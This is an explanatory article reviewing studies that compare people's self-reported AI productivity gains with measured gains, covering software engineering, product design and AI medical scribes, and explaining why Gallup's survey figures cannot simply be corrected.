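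In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates were lower for three questions about value, such as how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR's example of the difference is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Suppose nobody needs the dashboard, and building it takes four hours of a 40-hour week but would have taken 120 hours by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But they spent four hours less on their research, so the week was about 10% less valuable than one without AI.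 METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks", because people take them on only once AI has made them quick.

The value figures are still self-reports, and METR gives several reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and many of the other respondents were METR staff or their contacts. Two questions that should have produced matching answers produced different ones. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who presumably knew about the 2025 experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

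### More code at software companies

The volume of code can grow much faster than its value. In METR's first experiment, developers produced 47% more lines of code when they could use AI, comparing tasks predicted to take the same time, even though the tasks took them longer. Measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain.

In its study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the research group Epoch AI tried to account for the difficulty of each accepted change to the program by asking AI models to estimate how long it would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of core contributors' working days included changes estimated to require at least 24 hours of work in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

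METR (2026) had used a similar method on its own staff, with an AI model estimating time savings from 5,305 records of work with an AI coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that seven people completed their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. Several of them also estimated their own gains, and every answer was below the model's estimate. Their answers aren't necessarily underestimates, because the model also tended to give longer times than people did for the same tasks. In a sample of eight pull requests, about half of the estimated work was on things the person wouldn't have done without AI.

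*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) counts merged pull requests, which are code changes that a team has accepted, instead of using estimated times. The study covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and compares those who started using AI agents in early January 2026 with those who never used them. Both groups' earlier records were used to predict how many pull requests the first group would have merged without the agents. The first group merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from about 15% to 34%, and the increase lasted through the four months of the study.

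Merged pull requests are much better evidence than a count of lines, because a colleague normally has to review a change before the team accepts it. The result also understates AI's total contribution, since the engineers already had other AI coding tools. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those expecting a busy spring may have been more eager to start. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI tools, also caution that the number of merged pull requests does not measure the value they deliver.

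Faster coding can also create work for others, such as the people who review the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records on 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

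### Timed work outside software

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Moderators timed participants as they made three changes to a social media app's design. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written requests. Among people who finished the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time.

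Most of that gain came from the managers. The designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was too small to distinguish from zero. As in METR's first experiment, AI did little for specialists on work they already did quickly. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, which makes the tool, but an outside firm ran the sessions.

Doctors' computer records allow a comparison closer to Gallup's question. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* covers doctors who used an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. The records showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most of the doctors surveyed reported saving hours each week. Both sources show a saving, but they differ in its size. They aren't exactly comparable, because the records cover only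 frequent users, while the survey covered everyone and asked about work outside clinic hours.

A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues found a similar saving. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, it compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with several thousand who didn't. Adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours relative to the others, which is about 3% of the scheduled time.

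People's estimates can be much further off for very small tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 56 seconds per task. A second group did the tasks, and those randomly assigned to use AI finished only 7.5 seconds sooner than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower because writing a request to the chatbot took longer than answering.

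These were predictions by people who hadn't done the tasks, whereas Gallup asks people about work they have done. But people made the same mistake even after using AI. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, those who had just completed two tasks with AI were more inclined than others to think it would be faster on the next ones, and they chose it for 44.5% of tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. The timed participants reported less mental effort with AI despite saving almost no time, which is consistent with people mistaking ease for speed.

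### Programmers who underestimated their gain

Programmers in a 2022 experiment underestimated how much AI helped them. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired freelancers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Copilot users estimated, on average, that it had raised their productivity by 35%.

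Peng and colleagues compare the developers' estimated productivity gain of 35% with the measured 55.8% reduction in time, but the underestimate is larger than the gap between those figures. Finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means getting 126% more done per hour. A 35% productivity gain would have reduced the time by only about 26%.

The programmers' answers may not reflect their experience with the tool. Those who worked without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration afterwards, and their guesses of how much it would have helped them also averaged 35%. Each person did the task only once, so the Copilot users had no more basis for comparison than the others. They may have relied on a general impression of AI, which led them to underestimate Copilot's benefit on a short, standard task that suited it well.

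### Why the 65% has no correction factor

METR's 2025 result shows that capable people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, which is a reason for caution about Gallup's finding that 77% of people who use AI for coding report a productivity gain. But the result doesn't show how far to lower that figure, or the 65%, because the 39-percentage-point gap between the developers' estimates and their logged times is a difference in task time, while Gallup's figures are shares of people.

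Whether overestimates of AI's effect make Gallup's 65% figure wrong depends on the size of the gains, which Gallup did not ask about. If everyone who gave a positive answer overestimated the effect by five percentage points, the figure would still be correct if they all believed AI saved them 10% of their time, because they would really save 5%. But if they all believed it saved them 4%, they would really lose 1%, and none of them would have gained.

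The error also varies between settings. Specialists working on code they had known for years thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, while freelancers writing a simple program saved more time than they realized. Most of Gallup's respondents who use AI use it to write or search, often with newer tools, and nobody has timed a representative sample of them. METR's result casts doubt on the estimate that AI saves 2.2% of US work hours, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

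Some evidence suggests that overestimates are more common, at least in software. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds that studies often report positive effects, especially when they rely on developers' perceptions rather than objective measurements. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but so could differences in what the studies examine. The review counts 187 separate measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses five of them.

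People can also give an accurate answer to a question that leaves out important costs. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 415 software practitioners about many aspects of their work. Frequent AI users said they finished tasks faster and produced more, but also had a heavier code review burden. Their overall ratings stayed close to "no change". A single question about productivity might have drawn a more positive answer from them.

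*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) is a case study of technical workers who use coding agents. They reported saving a median of nine hours in the past week, and those who complained that AI had given them wrong or low-quality output reported the same saving as the others. The question covered only time that respondents gained or lost through their own tools, so it excluded any hours they spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated work. Gallup's question about individual productivity also leaves out those hours.
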